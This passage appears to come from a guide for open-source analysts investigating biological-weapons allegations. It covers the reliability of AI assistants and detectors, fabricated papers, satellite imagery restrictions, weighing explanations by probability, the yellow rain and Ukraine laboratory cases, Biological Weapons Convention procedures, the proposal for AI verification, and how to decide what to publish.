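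The revision separates how widely the claim has spread from how likely it is to be true. It also doesn't call the claim false, because a genuine whistleblower might have good reason not to sign a document. Dekens grades sources from A (reliable) to E (deceptive) and information from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (likely false). A claim that many anonymous accounts repeat from one origin might get only D3 or D4, meaning a weak source and a claim that is possibly true or doubtful.

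The analysts could next look for building permits, equipment tenders or older satellite images of the dairy. An unexplained purchase of laboratory ventilation for that address would give them a second piece of evidence, which more news stories about the same document would not.

### How often AI summaries go wrong

An analyst might ask an AI tool to do much of this work. Recent tests suggest that the answers are often useful but need checking against the original sources.

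The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran the broadest test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in 14 languages, with instructions to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

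Sourcing was the most common problem. In 31% of answers, the assistant gave no source, cited a page that did not support the claim, or made some other serious sourcing error. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, including some that also had serious sourcing errors, and 14% lacked important context. In one case, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact, changed the words of a quotation from it, and linked to a different outlet's video. The assistants refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the wider dataset, so an analyst could seldom rely on an assistant to refuse a question it could not answer reliably.

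These figures describe free products from mid-2025. Gemini accounts for much of the total, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants. The broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for readers. But the assistants were improving quickly. In the BBC's comparison with its own earlier study, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37%.

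Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six newer chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. Over 14 days in February 2026, they asked 2,100 factual questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting for six regional services. The best systems answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but scored 11–13% lower when they had to write their own answers. Analysts mostly ask open questions, so the lower scores are a better guide for them.

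Accuracy also fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an account of the same study. This is a particular danger for analysts, whose questions often include something they only suspect. For example, "What evidence is there that the Sellin site is a laboratory?" is a safer question than "When did the Sellin laboratory start work?", which assumes that there is a laboratory.

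The wording of a question can change how a model describes a picture. In tests by WITNESS, Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when the question was neutral. When the testers suggested that the picture came from the Los Angeles fires, Gemini's answer repeated that claim and added supporting details. An analyst can catch some of these errors by asking the same question several ways, but the answers may all contain the same mistake.

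Summaries of research tend to omit caveats. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarised. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when asked for accuracy, and three did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. Such errors can create false leads in a search for dangerous research. A paper might report that a virus grew faster in one type of cultured cell, and a model might summarise this as the virus being more infectious.

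Mistranslation is harder to measure. The EBU study found high error rates in every language, and Suzgun and colleagues found the lowest accuracy in Hindi, but neither result separates translation errors from poor search results or gaps in a model's knowledge. Some biological terms are also hard to translate. The Spanish word *bioseguridad* can mean either biosafety, which prevents accidents, or biosecurity, which prevents theft and misuse. Choosing the wrong meaning could make a budget for safety cabinets look like funding for a security programme. Someone fluent in the language should read the original of any passage on which a finding depends.

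### Fabricated and machine-written papers

AI tools also cite papers that don't exist, and some of these citations now appear in the scientific literature. Topaz and colleagues checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers for a 2026 study in The Lancet and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. According to the summary of these results in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

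Other fields show the same trend. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that invented references at one computing-education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. It started with 464 suspicious references from several conferences and journals, of which checking by hand confirmed only 30. Real references can look invented if they contain typing errors or come from publications that the main databases omit. Theses and journals in less widely read languages are especially likely to be wrongly flagged, and analysts who study foreign institutes depend on both.

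At the early 2026 rate, about 7,200 of 2,000,000 papers searched would contain an invented reference. The experiments in those papers may still be real, since a scientist can do real work and then let a language model write a careless bibliography. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports more invented references in papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing, and in papers by single authors and small teams. An analyst who finds an invented reference should check the rest of the paper before deciding whether to discard it.

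Invented references can also make it look as if research has been removed. Suppose a review article cites a 2024 study of a dangerous bacterium by an Arvenian institute, and the analyst can't find it. The analyst might suspect that the institute removed the study, when it never existed. Before concluding that the study was removed, the analyst should check the journal's contents list and archived copies of the institute's website.

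Wholly fabricated papers are a more serious problem. Many come from paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fake or low-quality articles to researchers who need publications. In 2025 Richardson and colleagues estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific papers doubled about every 15 years. Some of the apparent growth could come from better detection, and many fakes probably remain undetected.

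Fabricated papers affect literature monitoring in two ways. A program may correctly recognise a description of a dangerous experiment that nobody did, and analysts can rule out this false lead only by checking the data, the authors or the laboratory. Bought papers also distort publication counts. If an institute stops doing real research but its staff keep buying authorships, its output may look steady, and an analyst watching for a gap in publications won't see one.

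Machine-written prose is much more common than fabrication and much less worrying. Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for words that suddenly became popular in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT appeared, and estimated that language models had helped to write at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. Many of these researchers probably used the models to improve their English. The method can't identify which individual papers a model helped to write.

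### How reliable detectors are

Detectors of AI-written text vary widely in accuracy. In a 2025 working paper, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested several on 1,992 passages by people and on AI-written counterparts. The best commercial detector made almost no errors on passages of reasonable length, while an open-source one wrongly flagged a large share of the human writing. Even a very good detector can only help identify whether a person or a model wrote a text. It can't establish whether the text is true, because people can invent experiments and language models can describe real ones accurately.

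Image detectors have done worse on the kind of material analysts encounter. Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected real and fake media that circulated online in 2024. On these images, open-source detectors scored 45% lower than on older test sets on a standard measure of how well they separate fakes from genuine pictures. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic specialists. WITNESS also warns that public detectors often fail on compressed or low-quality files, and most pictures on messaging channels are compressed or low-quality. Both fakes and detectors have changed since these tests, so analysts need to test a detector on recent pictures like their own before relying on its score.

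General chatbots are not a substitute for verification. When WITNESS gave ChatGPT and Gemini an AI-generated picture of Times Square, both responded as if it were genuine and described its landmarks.

Dismissing a genuine image as fake is just as damaging as trusting a fake one. After an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*). A government accused of running an illegal laboratory could dismiss a genuine photograph in the same way. Alimardani and Rigot recommend recording a picture's origin when it is taken, which some phone apps can do. Most existing photographs have no such record, so a missing record doesn't suggest that a photograph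 is fake.

In *Approaching Visual Investigations in the Age of AI Manipulation*, a summary of a November 2025 talk, Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat argues that the established methods of checking images still work, but that investigators should not treat material they can't verify as evidence. This strict rule suits biological accusations. Under it, a detector score of "80% likely genuine" would justify more checking but could not support a finding.

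### Whether AI saves more checking than it causes

AI also helps people check sources. Nobody could have examined the references of 2.5 million papers by hand. Language models can translate reports in twenty languages, extract names and dates, and group stories that share unusual wording. Dekens uses AI himself and recommends it for such tasks, as long as the analyst still checks the sources.

The reply is convincing about tracing copies. Software can group a thousand near-identical stories almost as easily as ten, so flooding the internet with copies need not take up much more of the analyst's time. AI is also well suited to checks that have a definite answer in an accessible record, such as whether a cited paper exists or whether a quotation appears in the original.

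The case for using AI is weaker where the record contains no answer. In the Sellin example, AI might trace ten reports to one document in a few minutes, but it could not determine who wrote the document if the author left no identifying evidence. Fiorella reports that AI-generated material increasingly leads investigators to such dead ends, which take up their time. Adversaries may also try to mislead automated monitors, so a person should check the original material before anyone acts on a monitor's output.

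An analyst can test whether a tool saves time by running it on 20 old cases with known answers and counting the hours spent correcting its mistakes. If tracing a claim by hand takes five hours, and the tool takes one hour plus another hour of checking, the analyst gains three hours to look for new evidence. Most of the benefit comes from those three hours, because the analyst may learn more from a telephone call to the institute than from rereading the same documents.

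### When images and databases disappear

All of these checks depend on access, which can end suddenly. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reports that by 10 March the American company Planet Labs was delaying its images of the Middle East by two weeks. On 4 April the company announced that it would indefinitely withhold images of the conflict region, including those taken since 9 March, but release some case by case. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that it was complying with a US government request to all satellite imagery providers. Planet described the request as voluntary in an email quoted by The Jerusalem Post.

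Vantor, another large American provider, also limited access to parts of the region, but told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing policy. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet reopened its archive of the region in July. But Militarnyi described access as only partly restored in late November, and noted that the limits had covered Gaza and southern Lebanon as well as areas around American bases.

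The limits had a real security rationale, because Iran might have used commercial images to choose targets. But O'Connell said competitors, including Chinese companies, quickly offered pictures of the same places. If so, the limits may have hindered researchers more than they hindered Iran. The limits also made fakes harder to expose. An Iranian newspaper published an altered satellite image to claim damage to an American base in Bahrain, and the security consultancy FACT points out that such claims are harder to rebut when genuine images are unavailable.

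A two-week delay in satellite images hardly matters when an analyst is monitoring a laboratory that takes eight months to build, but it could matter a great deal after an explosion or a suspicious outbreak. Free Sentinel-2 images can partly fill the gap. At their best resolution, each pixel is ten metres across, so they can show a large new building but not the ventilation units on its roof.

Missing images can also distort an analyst's results. Suppose a team watches 40 sites, has recent images of only 30, and sees construction at three. It should report construction at three of 30 sites, because reporting three of 40 would count the ten sites without recent images as having no construction. The record needs separate entries for sites with no change and sites with no recent image.

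Analysts can also lose access to sources they have used for years, as happened when foreign researchers lost access to Chinese theses and when ProMED moved to paid subscriptions. In 2023 the social network X ended the free data access that many academics relied on, and in 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for following how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Both changes made it harder for outsiders to map who copied whom. Keeping dated copies, where the licence allows it, protects past work but doesn't provide new data.

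During an internet shutdown, local people may be unable to publish anything. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Alimardani and Rigot describe blackouts that hid evidence of abuses in Iran and in Ethiopia's Tigray region, and in Iran guards also searched phones at checkpoints for footage of protests. A disease outbreak during a shutdown could go unreported for weeks. If reports of illness from a region suddenly stop, an analyst should check whether its internet was working before concluding that people have recovered.

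## Judging a finding and deciding who should act on it

Analysts may establish that a document is genuine and that the laboratory it describes exists, and still disagree about what the people working there were trying to do. The same facts can fit a weapons programme, defensive research, ordinary science, an accident or a hoax. Analysts have to judge how likely each explanation is, how confident they are in that judgement, and who should hear about the finding.

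### Comparing explanations

Some of these explanations can be true at the same time. The 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk was an accident at a site that made weapons, so an analyst who treated "accident" and "weapons work" as alternatives would have got the case wrong. It is safer to ask separately whether the evidence is genuine, what happened, and what the work was for.

Suppose the analysts studying the Arvenian defence ministry's institute have found papers describing experiments with a bacterium that is missing from the country's treaty reports. They assign a starting probability to each of four explanations. They then learn that the institute has bought equipment that could grow far more bacteria than its research needs, and that the ministry refuses to discuss the work. They estimate how likely each of these two facts would be under each explanation. The numbers are illustrative.

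| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of the purchase | Chance of the refusal | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons work | 1% | 90% | 90% | 4% |
| Unreported biodefence | 49% | 60% | 60% | 81% |
| Ordinary research, carelessly reported | 40% | 20% | 30% | 11% |
| Planted or misread evidence | 10% | 30% | 30% | 4% |

To get the last column, the analysts multiply the three numbers in each row and divide by the sum of the four products. For weapons work this is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.0081, divided by 0.2175. The two facts nearly quadruple the probability of weapons work, but only from 1% to 4%, because a defensive laboratory that makes vaccines for troops might well buy the same equipment and keep equally quiet. The calculation assumes that the two facts are independent under each explanation. If the ministry is refusing to talk because of the purchase, the refusal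 is weaker evidence than the table's numbers imply.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the analysts had begun with a 10% chance of weapons work and 40% for biodefence, they would have ended with a 31% chance of weapons work. Two careful people could disagree that much about Arvenia before seeing this evidence, so the analysts should report the range of results and explain that it comes from different starting estimates.

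Analysts should therefore state probability and confidence separately. In the US intelligence agencies' published standards, "likely" means a probability of 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%, while confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. For example, one can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The Arvenian analysts could write that undeclared biodefence is the most likely explanation, and add in a separate sentence that their confidence is low because they guessed the starting probabilities and have no information from inside the institute. They should also say what would change their minds.

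### What could show a hostile purpose

Specialists call the Convention's test of purpose the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that analysts widely regard it as the key to understanding compliance, but diplomats rarely mention it directly. Under this criterion, what a laboratory owns can't settle whether it is breaking the treaty.

Secrecy doesn't settle a project's purpose either. In 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet, without a live agent in it, to learn how such a weapon would perform. US officials called the project defensive. Critics replied that the Convention's exception for peaceful purposes covers agents and toxins but not delivery devices. Defenders could answer that the Convention bans delivery devices only if they are designed for hostile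 use. An outsider who had discovered the project would have had evidence of capability, secrecy and an object built like a weapon, but would still have had to argue about its purpose.

Better evidence of an offensive programme comes from activities that a defensive one has little reason to carry out, such as filling munitions with a live agent, choosing targets or training troops to attack. Testimony from people who did the work can be strong if documents or physical evidence support it. A false explanation is also some evidence, especially when the truth would have been harmless. Iraq, for example, did itself more damage by inventing a story about hospital supplies than it would have by staying silent.

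Even a document that appears to prove intent needs careful assessment. Suppose the Arvenian analysts obtain an unsigned plan for using the bacterium against enemy troops. They think there is a 30% chance that such a plan would surface if the weapons explanation were true, 0.5% for biodefence and 0.1% for ordinary research. But if somebody is already planting evidence against Arvenia, the chance of a document like this is perhaps 20%. Adding the plan to the earlier table raises the probability of weapons work from 4% to 47%, and that of planted or misread evidence from 4% to 35%, so the document's origin is now the most useful thing to investigate. If the analysts could rule out forgery and error, the probability of weapons work would rise to about 73%. Much of the remaining doubt would be because defensive planners also write attack scenarios.

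### Yellow rain

The "yellow rain" dispute shows the risk of accepting one explanation before comparing it with others. From the mid-1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people and animals fell ill and died. Similar reports came from Cambodia and Afghanistan. In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced physical evidence that the substance contained trichothecenes, poisons made by moulds. The United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying the toxins to its allies, and in 1982 it attributed more than 10,000 deaths to chemical and toxin attacks in the three countries.

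Haig's physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia in which a university laboratory in Minnesota had found the toxins. The same laboratory later reported them in a few other samples, including human blood and urine. The US government also had the refugees' accounts and secret intelligence about military activity.

Then scientists found that the yellow spots were full of pollen. Some US officials suggested that the attackers had added it to help deliver the poison. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found a simpler explanation, which was that the spots were bee droppings. The pollen came from plants that grow in Southeast Asia, its composition varied from spot to spot, and many grains had lost their protein, as they do when a bee digests them. In 1984 Meselson and the bee biologist Thomas Seeley went to Thailand,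 where a swarm of wild honeybees flying too high to notice showered them with yellow droppings. In the 1970s, Chinese scientists had already traced a similar yellow shower in Jiangsu province to bees.

The US Army's own laboratory and British government scientists tested many more samples and couldn't confirm the toxin results. The moulds that make the toxins occur naturally in the region, so food or a person's blood could contain traces without an attack. A US team that worked in Thailand from 1983 to 1985 could not corroborate the early testimony, some of which was secondhand. Nobody found a munition containing the toxins.

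Bee droppings explain the spots very well but don't explain why people died. The dispute has continued partly because the two sides have often argued about different claims. Laotian and Vietnamese forces were attacking the Hmong, and many survivors still say that poison was one of the weapons. Sceptics attribute the deaths to disease, hunger and conventional weapons, perhaps with some riot-control gas. The US government has never withdrawn its accusation. In 2007 Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reanalysed a large set of declassified documents and concluded that the evidence strongly supported the use of chemical or biological weapons, although they could not reach a definitive judgement. A year later, Meselson and the British researcher Julian Robinson called the allegation discredited.

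A fair finding would separate the claims. It is very unlikely that the yellow spots were a toxin weapon, and confidence in that can be high because the pollen evidence is physical and others can repeat the tests. It is uncertain whether anyone used another chemical in some of the attacks, and confidence in any answer should be low because investigators gathered most of the testimony long afterwards and could not visit the sites.

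### Who can act on a finding

A researcher can report a suspected crime to the police, but only states can use the international procedures.

| Route | Who can start it | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police or a national regulator | Anyone with information | Search premises, check licences and prosecute | It may not act against its own government |
| Consultation under Article V | A party to the Convention | Put questions to another party, privately or at a formal meeting | Nobody can compel a full answer or an inspection |
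| Complaint under Article VI | A party to the Convention | Ask the UN Security Council to investigate a breach | It needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto |
| UN Secretary-General's mechanism | Any UN member state | Send experts to investigate alleged use of a weapon | It does not cover development or stockpiling |

National authorities are usually the right people to tell about an unlicensed laboratory or an individual threat, but they can fail to act, as when the FBI closed its first inquiry into the Reedley laboratory. Someone who reports a serious concern should record which agency received it and ask what happened next. Different agencies often handle the rules on pathogens, safety and fraud, so an agency may drop a case only because it falls outside its remit.

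Under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, parties agree to consult one another and cooperate to solve problems with the treaty. Most of these consultations can stay private. If they fail, a party can request a formal meeting open to all parties. Cuba was the first to do so, in 1997, over its claim that an American aircraft had released a crop pest. States examined the evidence and sent comments, and the chair reported that it was impossible to reach a definitive conclusion because the subject was technically complex and time had passed.

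Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention lets a party take a suspected breach to the Security Council with all the evidence it can provide. Parties have promised to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, so this route could have more force than a consultation. But five countries hold a veto, and several of them are among the states most often accused of breaches.

The Secretary-General's mechanism grew partly out of the yellow rain allegations. In 1980 the UN General Assembly asked for an investigation. The experts could not get into Laos, Cambodia or Afghanistan, and reported in 1982 that they had not proved the allegations but could not disregard the circumstantial evidence. The Assembly then asked for standing procedures, and in 1988 the Security Council endorsed the Secretary-General's role. The mechanism has no permanent inspectors and draws on experts and laboratories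 that governments nominate. In 2013 a team it sent to Syria collected samples and confirmed that the nerve agent sarin had been used, but the team's mandate did not include deciding who had used it.

An open-source analyst can contribute to any of these routes by giving a government a file that its own staff can check. But many delegations are too small to do much checking. CBW Events reports that some had only one person available for most of the August 2026 session, when several negotiations ran at the same time.

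### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, shortly after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia claimed that the United States had been supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. It presented contracts, correspondence, lists of pathogens and an American patent for releasing insects from a drone.

The documents showed a relationship that both governments acknowledged. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US Defense Department began paying to secure dangerous materials in former Soviet states, and a 2005 agreement extended this work to Ukrainian health laboratories. One would expect a public health laboratory that diagnoses disease to hold pathogens. The patent did not show that anybody had built the device, in Ukraine or anywhere else.

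Russia also treated orders to destroy samples as evidence of a cover-up. But the World Health Organization had advised Ukraine to destroy dangerous pathogens so that shelling would not release them. A weapons laboratory and a hospital laboratory would both have good reason to destroy samples with an army approaching, so the orders are little help in telling one from the other.

Russia first turned to Article V, putting its questions to the United States and Ukraine at a formal meeting in Geneva in September 2022. Both countries answered the questions and denied the accusation. Many states found the answers satisfactory, but Russia did not. Because the meeting worked by consensus, its report recorded no agreed conclusion.

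In October Russia became the first country to bring a complaint under Article VI. It proposed a commission of the Security Council's 15 members, which would report within weeks. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto.

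The vote decided only whether the Council would investigate, so the accusation itself had to be judged on evidence that was already public. UN disarmament officials had told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. Because the UN could not investigate, the officials' statement that they knew of no programme is only mildly reassuring. The main reasons to doubt the accusation are that the evidence fits ordinary public health work well and that nothing in it indicates weapons.

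Disagreement over how to record such allegations also prevented states from agreeing on a review of the treaty's articles at their five-yearly conference that December, according to a policy brief from GCSP, a security institute in Geneva. The states did create the working group that has been discussing verification since 2023.

### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was a surprise because the United States had rejected the draft verification protocol in 2001 and had been reluctant to discuss verification since. NTI welcomed the attention from a head of state. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*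 that Russia called the proposal "brilliant".

The speech did not explain what the system would examine or who would run it. Jean Pascal Zanders, a specialist who has attended the Convention's meetings for 29 years, describes what followed in *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026). The White House and State Department published no plan, and the United States submitted no working paper to the December 2025 session of the working group. Instead, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno spoke on 15 December at a lunchtime event in Geneva, where the first question on the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?"

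DiNanno suggested several uses for AI, including helping states fill in their annual treaty reports, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains and screening orders for synthetic DNA. DiNanno returned to verification in the last paragraph of the speech, calling for new thinking but not mentioning AI. Zanders reports that the American speakers then avoided a question about how to make AI ready for verification and maintain confidence in it.

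Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, make a more developed case that AI could help to enforce the treaty even without a formal verification system, by finding patterns and anomalies in research, procurement networks, satellite images and other open sources. They say the systems would have to be purpose-built, open to audit and under sustained human oversight, and would need international standards and multilateral cooperation to be legitimate. They also accept that AI cannot replace human judgement in decisions about compliance. An earlier article by Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists genetic surveillance for signs of unusual engineering as a possible use.

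Much of this is plausible, and earlier examples show software already doing parts of the job. Deciding what to do after the software flags a country is harder. Smith and colleagues, writing for SIPRI in March 2026, point out that the data, such as social media posts, preprints and genetic records, are incomplete and easy to misread without context. The Convention also has no agreed procedure for assessing an AI system's output, and no institution where an accused state could contest it. Smith and colleagues warn that without shared standards for choosing data and testing models, AI could amplify disagreements between states.

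The Ukrainian case suggests they are right. Suppose an AI system had flagged Ukraine's laboratories in 2022 because they held dangerous pathogens, received foreign military money and destroyed samples. All three observations would have been accurate. Russia would have cited the flag as proof, other states would have called it a false alarm, and nobody would have had the authority to examine the evidence and decide.

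Zanders wants verification, but his main complaint is that the proposal lacked substance. He is one of five people who prepared a briefing note described in Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026), which calls for a verification regime, a stronger institution and a permanent capacity to review science. James Revill, who wrote the UN primer on verifying the treaty, took a middle position in an October 2025 article, *How AI can—and cannot—improve verification of the Biological Weapons Convention*. Zanders counts it among the responses that were cautious but outlined ways for AI to help.

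Fluegel agrees that AI won't solve the verification problem but thinks specialists spent too much time on the technical details. In Fluegel's view, the speech was valuable because it showed interest from a government that had long resisted, and diplomats should have turned that interest into support for practical work. Fluegel warned in December 2025 that the opportunity was already slipping away.

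Later negotiations confirm both the opportunity and the warning. States broadly agree that their 2027 review conference should set up a new group on compliance and verification. In February 2026 the United States wanted that group to focus on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction, while many other states wanted a wider scope. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". By the end of that session, according to CBW Events, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the whole draft, and they had agreed on almost all of the subparagraphs about what the group might discuss. But agreement on each part is provisional until every state accepts the whole text.

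The working group's final session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that they had not yet agreed on the recommendations. No outcome was available that day. Consensus would create a place to discuss verification, though any verification system would still be years away. Failure could be damaging. The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding", and some individual delegates have already wondered whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice, because it bans the use of biological weapons and could cover investigations of alleged use.

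Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on using AI to make biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". Using AI to check an existing treaty is a different proposal, but both would face the difficulty of getting rival governments to accept a common judge.

### A smaller job for AI

AI could be useful to the Convention without being used to judge states. Smith and colleagues describe software that a government could run on its draft treaty report before submitting it. It would compare the draft with previous years' reports and with national laws, and flag errors such as a missing laboratory or a regulation that no longer existed. Officials would then correct the mistake or explain the change. This would help states whose reports are late or incomplete because they have few staff, and each government would keep control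 of its confidential information.

A shared system could also compare states' reports with public information and suggest questions. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes testing this in a voluntary one-year trial. If the software found a discrepancy, the state would receive a notice giving the reasons and have time to reply in writing. Only unresolved questions would go to consultation under Article V of the convention. The trial's organisers would measure whether reports became more complete, how many questions states resolved, and whether participants thought the process was fair.

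That procedure answers part of the SIPRI objection, because requesting clarification takes much less authority than issuing a verdict. The data would still be limited, because most states restrict access to their reports. By the same article's figures, a system that used only public reports would have had access to 39 of the 113 submitted in 2025, covering about a fifth of the treaty's parties. Its requests for clarification would therefore go mostly to states that had chosen to make their reports public.

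The volume of published research would add to this bias. If software wrongly flags 1% of harmless papers, a country that publishes 5,000 relevant papers will receive about 50 false flags, and one that publishes 100 will receive about one. Counting flags would make the first country look far more suspicious even if both obeyed the treaty. A trial should compare each country with its own earlier record and label restricted or missing reports separately. States could also let the system read restricted reports on a secure server, though they would have to agree on who ran it.

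### Deciding what to publish

An analyst with a finding has to weigh the value of warning people against the harm to anyone accused. Publishing can also expose a source or spread information that would help someone make a weapon. The order in which the analyst considers these risks affects the result, because publishing is hard to reverse. The following procedure starts with the steps that do the least damage if the finding is wrong.

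1. If people may be in danger now, tell the health authorities or police the same day and say how uncertain the finding is. A warning about symptoms or a contaminated place can go out without naming a culprit, so it needs much less certainty than an accusation.
2. Ask somebody who did not work on the case to argue for the best innocent explanation. If that explanation survives, keep investigating or report only the unexplained fact.
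3. Put the specific facts to the institution and give it a fixed time to answer, unless asking would endanger a source or prompt someone to destroy evidence. In those cases, go first to an authority that can preserve the evidence.
4. Choose a recipient that has the power to act and is not itself under suspicion. This may be a regulator for a private laboratory, or another government for a state programme.
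5. Remove anything that would identify a source or help someone cause harm. A photograph may identify the person who took it if only three employees could enter the room. A collection of public facts can also be more dangerous than any of them separately, so a biosecurity specialist should read the complete draft.
6. Publish the narrowest claim that serves the public, with its confidence level, the reply from the accused and a way to submit corrections.

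A serious weakness of private reporting is that officials can bury an embarrassing finding. The analyst should therefore set a date for reviewing the case when sending the report. If no one has acted by then and the danger continues, the argument for publishing is stronger. It is strongest when the responsible authority is the one accused. But an official's silence isn't new evidence of guilt, so it should not change the analyst's confidence in the finding.

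Removing dangerous details also makes a finding harder to check. The analyst can partly solve this by giving the full file to two or three independent specialists, then publishing what they could confirm and, with their permission, their names. Readers will still have to trust those specialists. If the claim can't persuade anyone without the dangerous details, the analyst should give it to a competent authority and not publish it.

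Before the unsigned plan appeared, the Arvenian analysts put the probability of weapons work at 4%. If they consider a false accusation nine times as bad as missing a real weapons programme, they would need a probability of 90% before naming one. They have no reason to think anyone is in immediate danger. They write to the institute and to Arvenia's contact point for the Convention, list the papers, ask why the bacterium is missing from the reports, and allow 60 days for a reply.

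If none comes, they could publish this statement:

> Three papers by the institute describe experiments with a bacterium that Arvenia's public treaty reports do not mention. The institute and the government did not answer questions about it. Undeclared defensive research is the most likely explanation, though careless reporting is also possible. The analysts found no direct evidence of weapons work.

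They would send the same file to a few governments that are parties to the Convention, any of which could raise the question under Article V. If they then received the unsigned plan, they would leave it out of the public statement until they knew where it came from.
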